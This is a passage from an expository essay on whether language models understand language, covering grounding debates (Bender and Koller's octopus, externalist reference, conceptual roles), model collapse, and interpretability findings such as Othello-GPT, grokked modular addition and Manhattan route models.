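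Having the right experiences doesn't protect people from the mistake that Frank Keil found with helicopters and bicycles. He and his fellow psychologist Leonid Rozenblit measured it in twelve studies published in 2002. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets, piano keys and cylinder locks, then to write a step-by-step explanation of how some of the devices work and rate themselves again. Among the 16 Yale graduate students in the first study, the ratings fell, and they were still low after the students tried to answer a question that required a real grasp of the mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker or absent when people rated their knowledge of procedures or the plots of films, which suggests that they weren't simply overconfident about everything. People seem to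 mistake the ability to recognise the parts of a lock, or to work one, for knowledge of how the parts work together.

Krzanowski argues that even full consciousness isn't enough for understanding. He imagines a person who deliberately draws each sign while copying Egyptian hieroglyphs but has no idea what any of them means. Neither his example nor the experiments show that understanding can occur without any conscious experience. Bourget could say that his theory is about conscious grasp rather than confidence, and that the Yale students felt confident about zips without consciously grasping how they work.

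### Consciousness in present systems

If understanding, or some of it, requires consciousness, we need a way to tell whether an AI system is conscious. Asking the system does not help, for the reason ChatGPT's remarks about Searle illustrate. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and a group of neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists proposed using theories of human consciousness instead. They identified the features that several leading theories treat as important and described them in computational terms, which gave them a list of 14 "indicator properties" to look for in a machine.

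Several of the 14 indicators come from global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised systems, such as those for vision, speech and memory, that work in parallel. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. The workspace has limited capacity, so contents compete to enter it. The indicators drawn from the theory are specialised modules, a workspace with a bottleneck, broadcast from the workspace to every module, and attention that can call on the modules one after another to carry out a complex task. A system with more of the 14 indicators is a better candidate for consciousness, but even having all of them would not prove that it is conscious. Butlin, Long and their colleagues judged that none of the systems they examined in 2023 was a strong candidate, but they saw no obvious technical barrier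 to building a system that satisfied the indicators.

Their method takes as a working hypothesis that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Searle denies this, and they don't claim to have proved it, so the list can't settle their disagreement with him. People who already find the hypothesis plausible can use the list to guide their search for consciousness.

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like set of representations in a language model. On global workspace theory, such a structure bears on access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, report and the control of action. In the 1990s Block distinguished this from phenomenal consciousness, which is what Strawson and Bourget mean by experience. A system could conceivably have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. Access may matter to understanding in its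 own right, since a system that can use the same information in many different tasks is better placed to say what follows from it. A workspace is evidence of experience only for someone who accepts both global workspace theory and the working hypothesis. Searle's objection would still apply, because he could compute the workspace's contents by hand in his room.

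## How a system's words and internal states come to be about the world

Grounding is the connection that makes a word or an internal state be about a particular thing in the world. The man in Searle's Chinese room doesn't know that one of his symbols stands for a hamburger, but something must have made it stand for a hamburger and not a bus. If "drought" in a model's output isn't grounded, the sentence "the drought will last until March" is neither true nor false, and a water company that treats it as a forecast has supplied all the meaning itself.

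### A dictionary and an octopus

The psychologist Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem in 1990 with a dictionary. Suppose someone who knows no language has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains a string of shapes with more shapes. With an English dictionary, the same learner might go from "rain" to "cloud" and back to "rain" without finding out what either word refers to. Harnad thought that programs built on symbols had the same problem, but he was more hopeful than Searle. He proposed tying symbols to sensory representations, such as the image an object casts on the eye. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, object that this only ties one representation to another and leaves open how the sensory one comes to be about anything. They think the difficulty older programs had with symbols also arises for language models with vectors,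 the lists of numbers that stand for tokens.

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the problem to language models in a thought experiment, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) retell in *Agentic Large Language Models*. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An extremely clever octopus listens in and learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It handles small talk well, but when the islander asks for help fending off a bear, it fails because it has never had access to the things the words refer to.

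Bender and Koller use "form" for any observable realisation of language, such as marks or bytes, as *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explains. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model learns only from form.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.
3. Form alone doesn't reveal that relation.
4. Therefore a model that learns only from form cannot learn meaning.

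The argument that a model trained only on text cannot understand language depends almost entirely on whether that text gives the model nothing but form. Researchers disagree about the conclusion too. In a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, about half agreed that such a model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

The bear example is weaker evidence than it once seemed. Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail if someone asked how to build a coconut catapult, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. The octopus had only two people's chat to learn from, whereas a model's training text contains many descriptions of bears and catapults. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore tell a version in which the islanders never notice the switch. That version relies on the intuition that the octopus's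 messages mean nothing in themselves, much as Searle's story relies on an intuition about the room.

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch linguistic forms together by probability without reference to meaning. Although the phrase suggests copying, models also produce new text. This doesn't refute the claim about meaning, because the octopus in Bender's earlier thought experiment also composes new messages.

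The philosopher Christoph Durt accepts that claim but finds the parrot comparison too simple. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, he separates two things that people call context. Co-text is the text surrounding a word. Context in the full sense also includes the situation, the people involved, what they want and the life they share. A language model has only co-text, whereas a child who learns the word "cat" from a single example already knows the animal and interacts with the adult who names it.

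Durt uses the distinction against the computer scientist Christopher Manning. Manning argued that someone who hears that a shehnai is like a traditional Indian oboe learns part of what "shehnai" means, and that models learn meanings from connections between words in the same way. Durt replies that the explanation helps only a person who already knows some of the other words, and that a model starts with none. Even so, he thinks co-text can make up for a surprising amount of missing context, because its patterns come from people using language in real situations. This brings him fairly close to the first group of critics, though he still denies that models understand anything.

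### Reference inherited from human speakers

Suppose that ants at a picnic happen to trace a pattern in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use this pair to argue that language models get more than form. The ants' pattern isn't about anybody, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it is false because Kurt Gödel proved the result. The message is about Peano even though Luke couldn't tell him from Gödel. All Luke has read about Peano is one short article that made the same mistake, so the only description he has of Peano fits Gödel.

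Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano because of its history. He got it from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano himself. This view, called externalism, comes from the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam. In one of Putnam's examples, a person who can't tell elms from beeches points at an elm and says "this is a beech". We take the person to have said something false, so the word must refer to beeches despite the speaker's ignorance. The words in a model's training text have histories like these, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's "Peano" may refer to Peano for the same reason.

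For a language model's words to inherit their reference from ours, the model would have to count as part of our linguistic community, and membership may take more than fluent output. Kripke held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. Somebody who likes the sound of "Napoleon" and gives the name to an aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses this requirement to argue against inherited reference, because it is doubtful that models intend anything.

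Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the intention can be slight. Small children refer to things without any thoughts about reference or linguistic communities, so at most the view needs an implicit intention to go along with other speakers. They leave open whether models have even that. Other philosophers would weaken the requirement or drop it. According to Millière and Buckner, Steffen Koch argues that a model's design, which makes it continue past patterns of use, plays the role that intentions play in people, and Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can be enough. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to a cultural technology whose output gets its meaning from the human text it draws on. They note that their view has difficulty with cases where a model makes a picture out of typed characters and names its parts, because no earlier speaker can have passed those names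 on.

The objection about intention is much stronger against the claim that the model refers to something than against the claim that its words do, and Mandelkern and Linzen defend only the latter. A photocopy of a drought warning is about the drought, though the photocopier intends nothing. But inherited reference contributes little to understanding. The photocopier doesn't understand the warning, and Luke understands almost nothing about Peano.

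### Functions acquired through training

Coelho Mollo and Millière make the stricter demand that states *inside* the model represent things in the world. They take their conditions from theories about brains. First, the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke does about fire. Second, the system must have acquired, through evolution or learning, the function of using the state to carry that information. A state must be able to be wrong to represent anything, and smoke can't be wrong because it has no such function. Certain neurons in the visual system do have one, because natural selection kept them for responding to edges. When one of them fires with no edge in view, that firing is an error.

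A language model meets the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote its training text were in contact with the world. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium are no more direct. The second condition is harder to meet, because the model is trained to predict the next token in a text. If the text gives the wrong year for a drought, a model that predicts that year has succeeded at its task.

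Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training supplies the missing function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model writes several answers to a prompt and people rank them by standards that usually include truthfulness. Developers train a second model to predict those rankings, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Success then depends partly on how the world is, and a false statement counts as a failure. The model need not be accurate for its internal states to represent the world. Prey animals' alarm states represent predators even though the animals often react to predators that aren't there. A weaker, temporary version of this function can arise within a single prompt when a few worked examples set a task with a right answer, such as matching colour names to colour codes.

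The weak point of this proposal is that raters who can't check an answer will prefer whatever seems true to them. A rater reads an answer about a reservoir without looking at the reservoir, so training might give the model the function of sounding right to raters. The same puzzle arises in biology. If a frog's neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees, we have to explain why it represents flies and not flies-or-bees. The usual answer is that it has the function of detecting flies, but this helps with a language model only where training separated truth from plausibility. This is likely for computer programs, which somebody can run, but much less likely for statements about rainfall in a particular valley.

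*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain from grounding if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that grounded states may be a crucial step towards understanding but are probably not enough for it, and they do not claim that grounding is evidence of understanding.

They also deny that a system needs senses or a body to be grounded. In their thought experiment, an implant called a sensorigraph records everything its wearer perceives and does over a lifetime. Engineers collect the recordings of millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds. This network would connect the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movements of a kick, as Harnad wanted, yet it would have learned everything from data about other people's contact with the world. A text model also learns from such data, though its data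 is poorer. The thought experiment is effective against the idea that grounding requires pictures and sounds, but less so against the view that a body matters because its owner acts and has to live with the results, since the network doesn't act either.

### A word's role among other words

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) question whether meaning needs reference at all. "Perpetual motion machine" and "justice" are both meaningful, although no such machine exists and nobody can point to justice. In their view, a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and text is full of evidence about those relations. Someone grasps "drought" by knowing that it involves a lack of rain, that crops may fail, that reservoirs fall, and that a single wet afternoon won't end it.

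Some experimental evidence supports the claim that models pick up such relations. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples that paired direction words like "left" and "north" with positions in a grid of typed characters. GPT-3 could then handle direction words that weren't in the examples. It also coped when they rotated the grid, but van Duijn and colleagues report that it didn't when Patel and Pavlick scrambled the pairing. This suggests that it relied on how the directions relate to one another.

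The same experiment illustrates a problem with relying on structure alone. The relations among north, south, east and west stay the same however one turns the compass, so they can't determine which way north is. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that there are indefinitely many coherent networks of concepts, so something besides coherence has to connect one of them to our world. Putnam's best-known example illustrates the same problem. He imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on the two planets made the same inferences using the word "water", but they were talking about different liquids.

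Defenders of conceptual roles can accept that reference needs something more and still say that relations make up much of meaning. They then face the problem of holism. If a word's meaning depends on the whole network, any new belief about droughts slightly changes what all the other words mean, and two people with different beliefs never mean quite the same thing. Ned Block, who developed an influential version of the view, doubted that a word's role is its meaning, as opposed to something that helps determine it. His version also included links to perception and action in a word's role. A text-only model has neither perception nor action in any ordinary sense, so the lack of a body counts against it more here than on the other two views. Words like "and" and "or" escape most of these problems, because their role is plausibly all there is to their meaning.

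Despite its difficulties, this reply is the one most closely connected to understanding in the sense of being able to say what would change if something were different. Luke can refer to Peano without knowing what follows from anything Luke says about him, whereas a system that has the role of the word "drought" right can say what follows from a drought.

### "Drought" in three kinds of system

A drought is a shortage of water compared with what is usual for a place and season, so it cannot be recognized at a glance. A photograph of cracked mud might show a drought or a normal dry season. The word "drought" is therefore useful for examining what pictures and measurements add. The table compares a text-only model trained with human feedback, a model that also takes images, and an agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) that can look up rainfall and reservoir levels.

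| View | What "drought" requires | Text-only model | Model with images | Agent with live data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | A link outside language, especially an intention to communicate | No | A partial link, but no clear intention | A closer link, and the intention is still in doubt |
| Durt | A place in a shared life where droughts matter | No | No | No |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Membership of a community whose use of the word leads back to droughts | Possibly | Possibly, for the same reason | Possibly, for the same reason |
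| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Internal states that carry information about droughts and have the function of doing so | Yes, if feedback rewarded truth about droughts | Images alone don't supply the function | Better information, but the function still depends on learning |
| Piantadosi and Hill | The right connections to rain, crops, reservoirs and so on | Largely | More connections | Also something like perception and action |

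Images would help a model tell a dry riverbed from a full one, but according to all of these views, they do not change the word "drought" from meaningless to fully meaningful.

The agent is the harder case. Suppose it reads that a reservoir is 31% full and recommends a hosepipe ban. Durt argues that sensors would only give a language model more co-text, and that it makes no fundamental difference to the model whether the readings are real or invented. Neither the agent nor an engineer in a control room can tell from the number alone whether it is real. But if the sensor works, the agent's recommendation changes when the reservoir does, which wouldn't happen with invented readings. This dependence on the reservoir is a real connection to the world, even though the readings reach the model as text. The engineer has other connections as well, since she can drive out and look, and she knows from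 her own life what it is like when the taps run dry.

Van Duijn and colleagues agree that agents that act weaken the octopus argument. An agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback from the world on its use of "delete". They add that such feedback mostly arrives as text in the agent's working input, and changes the underlying model only if developers later train on it. To their knowledge, nobody has tested whether acting changes a model's internal representations of the things it acts on. When a system makes a recommendation about water, live data mainly affects whether it is right that there is a drought this week. A text-only model could use "drought" with its ordinary reference and still be describing a drought that ended before its training did. Neither live data nor training text guarantees knowledge of local circumstances, such as which farms have their own wells.

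### Training on text that other models wrote

The argument for inherited reference starts from text that people wrote. Much new text online now comes from language models, and developers also use them to generate training text. On an externalist view, this adds links to the chain but need not break it, since people often pass on words for things they have never seen. But a word's reference can change as it is passed on. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and became the island's name through a misunderstanding usually traced to Marco Polo. The function that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe also becomes less secure if models rate answers in place of people, because training then rewards answers that another model rates as true.

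Experiments have mostly measured the quality of generated text rather than its reference. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. Quality declined over the generations. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The researchers called this decline model collapse. Unusual material tends to disappear first, and later the output becomes narrow and repetitive. The decline was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original human text in each round.

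Sampling alone explains part of the loss. Suppose that one sentence in 10,000 concerns flash droughts, which develop within weeks, and that the next model learns from 10,000 sentences drawn at random. The chance that none of them mentions a flash drought is

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If the topic drops out, later models have nowhere to recover it from.

The effect of training on machine-written text depends heavily on whether that text replaces human text or is added to it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compared the two. In a simple statistical model, the error after n rounds of replacement is n times the error after one round. If each round's data are added to all the earlier data, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the error after one round. The paper's experiments with small language models showed the same contrast. Developers rarely discard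 all their human text, so the jackrabbit example is an extreme case rather than a forecast.

The ninth model's "jackrabbit" may still refer to jackrabbits, if Mandelkern and Linzen are right about inherited reference. But the model has lost information about church towers, along with the connections that Piantadosi and Hill consider central to meaning. A model trained carelessly on machine-written text could keep using "drought" to refer to droughts while retaining less and less information about unusual ones.

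## What has been found inside language models

Two programs can give the same answers and work quite differently inside, as the table and the formula for falling objects did. Researchers can record every number a language model computes, which nobody can do with a brain, but they must then work out what the numbers do. This field is called mechanistic interpretability. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, sort its findings into three tiers: concepts, facts and principles. Like Jonathan Kvanvig, they take understanding to mean grasping connections. A concept connects the many appearances of one thing, a fact connects different things, and a principle connects many facts.

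Some researchers conclude that language models contain structures that can support understanding, alongside much cruder ones. The clearest evidence comes from tiny networks trained on a single task.

### Concepts as directions

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. For example, the further the point lies in the "bridge" direction, the more strongly the model represents the text as related to bridges. Researchers call such a direction a feature.

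Features rarely line up with single neurons, because a model has far more concepts to represent than neurons in a layer. It seems to represent them all by letting their directions overlap slightly. In ordinary space, only three directions can be at right angles to one another, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for enormous numbers of directions that are nearly at right angles. Few features are active in any one passage, so they seldom interfere with one another. Single neurons are hard for researchers to interpret, however, because each can take part in hundreds of features.

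To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce a layer's activity. It has many more units than the layer, but training penalises it unless nearly all of them stay close to zero. It therefore has to represent each piece of text with a few active units, and researchers hope that each unit will match one feature. They then name each unit after reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

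In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic, and found millions of features. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic reports that it is active for mentions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek, and for pictures of it. A feature for bridges in general would respond to all of these too, so the researchers checked that the strongest activations occurred only when the text or picture was about this bridge. Other features are more abstract, such as one for transport infrastructure that responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes.

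Anthropic's researchers then changed what Claude wrote by fixing the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude ordinarily answered that it had none, but with the feature turned up it claimed to be the bridge and described its orange colour and suspension cables. The public could briefly talk to a version of the model altered in this way, and Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how the model's replies began to focus on the bridge.

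But ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation, so the experiment shows that the feature *can* drive the output and tells us less about its role in an ordinary conversation about San Francisco. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* also objects that researchers name features after their strongest activations, and that most of the time this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that sparse autoencoders can split one feature into several or pick up statistical artefacts. The evidence is good that the model groups different descriptions of the same thing, but weaker on exactly what each group contains. Recognising the bridge under many descriptions also requires much less than predicting what would happen to traffic if it closed.

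### Keeping track of a board

Beckmann and Queloz suggest that a model can store a fixed fact, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco, in the connections between features. Facts that change are harder to track. The best-known experiment on this uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves doesn't directly show a square's current colour, because its disc may have changed several times.

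Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C5". They didn't give it the rules or show it a board, and they represented the 60 playable squares as arbitrary symbols. After the network had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They trained another version without any game that opened with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. On those games, its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, and it can't have memorised them because it had never seen them.

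To find out whether the network represented the board, they used probes. A probe is a small, separate program that tries to read some fact from a network's activity. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

w · x + b,

where x is the list of numbers in one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. A positive result means that the fact holds. In a layer of only three numbers, with x = (2, 1, 3), w = (1, −2, 0.5) and b = −1, the result is 2 − 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the probe answers yes. Researchers choose w and b using positions where they know the right answer, then test the probe on other positions. For a square that can be black, white or empty, the probe computes three scores and picks the highest.

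The linear probes misread more than 20% of the squares. Probes with an extra layer, which can combine the numbers in non-linear ways, misread as few as 1.7%. The same kind of probe misread about a quarter of the squares when Li and colleagues applied it to an untrained network. Most of the information must therefore have come from training, and not from the more powerful probe working out the board itself from traces of the moves.

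Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation for the failure of the linear probes. When they used linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" for the player about to move, instead of black, white or empty, up to 99.6% of the classifications were correct. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so no single direction stands for black.

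### Information that a network carries and information that it uses

A successful probe shows that an observer can recover some information from a network, but not that the network uses it. An accountant could probably work out from a supermarket's receipts whether yesterday was hot, but the tills don't use the temperature to add up the bill. The activity in Othello-GPT might likewise contain information about the board that has no effect on its predictions. Researchers can test this by changing that information and seeing whether the predictions change to match.

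Li and colleagues paused the network partway through its calculation, altered its activity until the probe's reading changed for one square, and let the calculation continue. Changing one disc from white to black makes some moves legal and others illegal. If N moves were legal on the edited board, they compared these with the network's top N predictions and counted every wrong move and every omission. Measured against the edited board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The researchers ran 1,000 of these tests, then another 1,000 with positions that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The results from the impossible positions are more persuasive because those positions could not have appeared in the training data.

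The edit by Nanda and colleagues was even simpler. They added a multiple of one direction to the network's activity,

x′ = x + αd,

where d might be the "mine" direction for a particular square and α sets the size of the change. Changing a disc's colour in this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

These results make a strong case that Othello-GPT has an internal model of the board, meaning a representation that preserves the board's structure and that the network uses. Some researchers use a weaker definition. *MetaOthello* (2026) describes a working definition of a world model as an internal representation sufficient to reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. Probe results alone could show that a network meets this definition, so people who agree on all the measurements can still disagree about whether the network has a world model.

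In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

Even this small network probably uses a cruder rule alongside its board to find legal moves. From about the middle of a game, it often reaches the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board appears. Most empty squares are legal moves by the end of a game, so the cruder rule may be enough. Beckmann and Queloz take this as a sign that the network relies less on its board late in the game. But when Nanda and colleagues edited the board in 1,000 late positions, the predictions still followed the edits, with an average of only 0.11 errors.

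### From memorised sums to a method

The evidence for Beckmann and Queloz's top tier, principles, comes mainly from an even smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers from 0 to 112, with the count starting again from 0 whenever the total reaches 113, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs.

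The model at first memorised its training sums, and soon got them all right but did badly on sums it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on those rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

The researchers worked out how the finished network did the sums. It treats each number as an angle and adds by rotating. In the simplest version, one step is 360° / 113, or about 3.186°, so 55 becomes 175.2° and 71 becomes 226.2°. Together they make 401.4°, which is the same position on the circle as 41.4°, the angle for 13. The network represents angles by their sines and cosines and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

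cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

For 55 and 71 this gives

(−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) ≈ 0.75,

which is the cosine of 41.4°. A matching formula gives the sine.

The network then scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the total. The right answer scores 1, because the angle is zero. But in this simple version 14 scores 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The actual network uses five faster rotations, in which each step is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. Adding the five scores with equal weight (the network's own weights differ) gives 5 for the answer 13. For 14 it gives

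0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97 ≈ −1.97.

A wrong answer may do well on one rotation, but the others rule it out.

Intervention also showed that this network uses this method. Its errors increased sharply when the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, but its performance improved when they removed everything except those five.

The researchers could also follow the method as it developed. The network mainly memorised for the first 1,400 passes, then built up the rotation method until about pass 9,400. Its results on unseen sums stayed poor until the last phase, when the memorised answers faded. Training included weight decay, a rule that constantly pulls the network's numbers towards zero. This favours one general method, which needs smaller numbers than thousands of separate answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never learned to solve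 unseen sums. For thousands of passes, a test on new sums would have missed the general method as it formed.

The network began like the table of falling times and ended like the formula. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the result meets the main conditions philosophers set for explanatory understanding, because it unifies many facts, compresses them, and extends to new cases. That is fair, but the new cases are only the other 70% of a single finite table. A person who understood the clock could immediately work out 55 + 71 on a clock with 100 hours, while the network has no way to take that question as input.

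Correct answers on every sum also don't show which method a network uses. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention, the mechanism language models use to draw on earlier tokens, can learn the same task without using these trigonometric formulas.

### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

The most detailed evidence on the other side concerns taxi routes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions through Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions, but no map. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes varied to imitate traffic, and a third from random wandering.

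The networks all succeeded by the usual standards. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path between new pairs of places 97% of the time. Linear probes correctly identified the current intersection from the networks' activity in more than 90% of cases.

Vafa and colleagues doubted that checking one turn at a time could show much. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns hardly ever fill up.

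They therefore designed tests that look further ahead. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from there, and one test measures how consistently this holds for a network. Another test compares two different situations. Some continuations are possible in only one of them, and the test measures what share of these the network correctly tells apart. They also introduced detours by replacing some of a network's chosen turns with other legal ones. The results are below, with 100% as a perfect score.

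| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Same place, same continuations | Different places told apart | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers also tried to draw the map that each network's routes implied, using real streets where possible and adding false ones only when a route required them. Even for the network trained on random wandering, the map included streets that ran in physically impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets. Occasional mistakes alone don't explain this, because correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to Manhattan.

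Planning a detour means answering a what-if question about what the driver should do if a street is closed. The networks trained on efficient routes could hardly do this, though they gave excellent directions when nothing unusual happened. The probe results had not revealed this weakness, since a network can represent where the taxi is without coherently representing how the streets connect.

The third network shows that this failure isn't inevitable. Its routes included streets that no sensible driver would choose, but it handled detours much better, still producing valid routes 74% of the time when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns at random. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello when they tested two of Li's networks, one trained on random games and the other on human championship games. The random-game network did well on the new tests and played almost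 perfectly when forced to change moves, while the championship network failed immediately. Networks seem to build better internal models when their training data cover odd situations as well as sensible ones, which helps reconcile the edited-board result with the impossible streets. Text written by people is probably closer to the championship games, since people write mostly about what normally happens, though it also includes fiction, mistakes and speculation.

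Vafa and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in large language models, using puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 answered correctly every time the clues determined where everyone sat. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, scoring 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. Testing only the fully determined puzzles would have missed this problem. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

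### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa and other colleagues turned to physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on the paths of planets, and it learned to predict future positions accurately. Then they trained it further to predict the force on a planet. If the network had worked out something like Newton's law, in which the force between two bodies is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

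where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant, this should have been an easy step. Instead its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravitation, and a different law for each part of the data. The researchers concluded that the network had picked up a collection of local rules of thumb.

Predicting orbits doesn't strictly require knowledge of forces. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths accurately before Newton was born, and he surely understood something about them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) uses the two men to distinguish a geometric fit, which predicts what happens next, from the physical mechanism that explains why. The mechanism matters for working out what would happen under different conditions. Newton's law implies that if the Sun had twice its mass and the Earth kept its present distance, a year would last about 258 days. No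 one could work that out from a description of the Earth's actual path alone. The network didn't match even Kepler, who found one set of laws for every planet, at least when the researchers tested it on forces.

*From Kepler to Newton* says the reason for this failure is still unclear. The network was as large as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and was trained on as many as 20 billion tokens. More data of the same kind may simply make the network better at fitting curves.

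### Rules and shortcuts side by side

Large models use both rules and shortcuts, often while answering the same question. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Claude 3.5, a family of Anthropic models from 2024, adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates that the answer is about 92, while other parts work out that its last digit is 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. Neither process alone is the addition children learn in school, but together they form a method that works for many sums.

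A model can also use several routes to answer a factual question. When Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make sports in general more likely answers, including football, while the name makes basketball more likely and the alternatives less likely. Only the second route depends on a fact about Jordan, since the first would help with any athlete.

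Some of these routes interfere with each other. Beckmann and Queloz report research on syllogisms, arguments in which a conclusion follows from two premises. The researchers found a mechanism in a language model that handled the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that responded to the content could overwhelm it, so the model could contain the right rule and still give the wrong answer. It was less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than a valid argument that apples are fruits.

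Researchers can partly separate a model's general mechanisms from its specialised ones. Beckmann and Queloz describe work by Merullo and colleagues, who looked for connections that matter across many inputs and connections that matter for only a few. Removing the specialised connections made the model worse at reciting passages word for word and answering factual questions from memory, but largely preserved its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions about a text it was given. This suggests that some general abilities don't depend on memorised passages, though it doesn't show that the general mechanisms are free of shortcuts.

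People take shortcuts too. Beckmann and Queloz think we differ from language models because we can override our shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain many facts, and that this is part of why we trust people who understand a subject. But the graduate students overrated their knowledge of zips and locks, which suggests that we don't do this very reliably. Still, the mixture of general rules and shortcuts makes it even harder to judge a model from its answers, because it may use a general rule on one occasion and a partly memorized example on the next.

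### From small networks to large ones

Othello-GPT has eight layers, the clock-arithmetic network has one, and each learned a single task. A commercial language model learns thousands of tasks from text, and its designers don't know in advance what it should represent.

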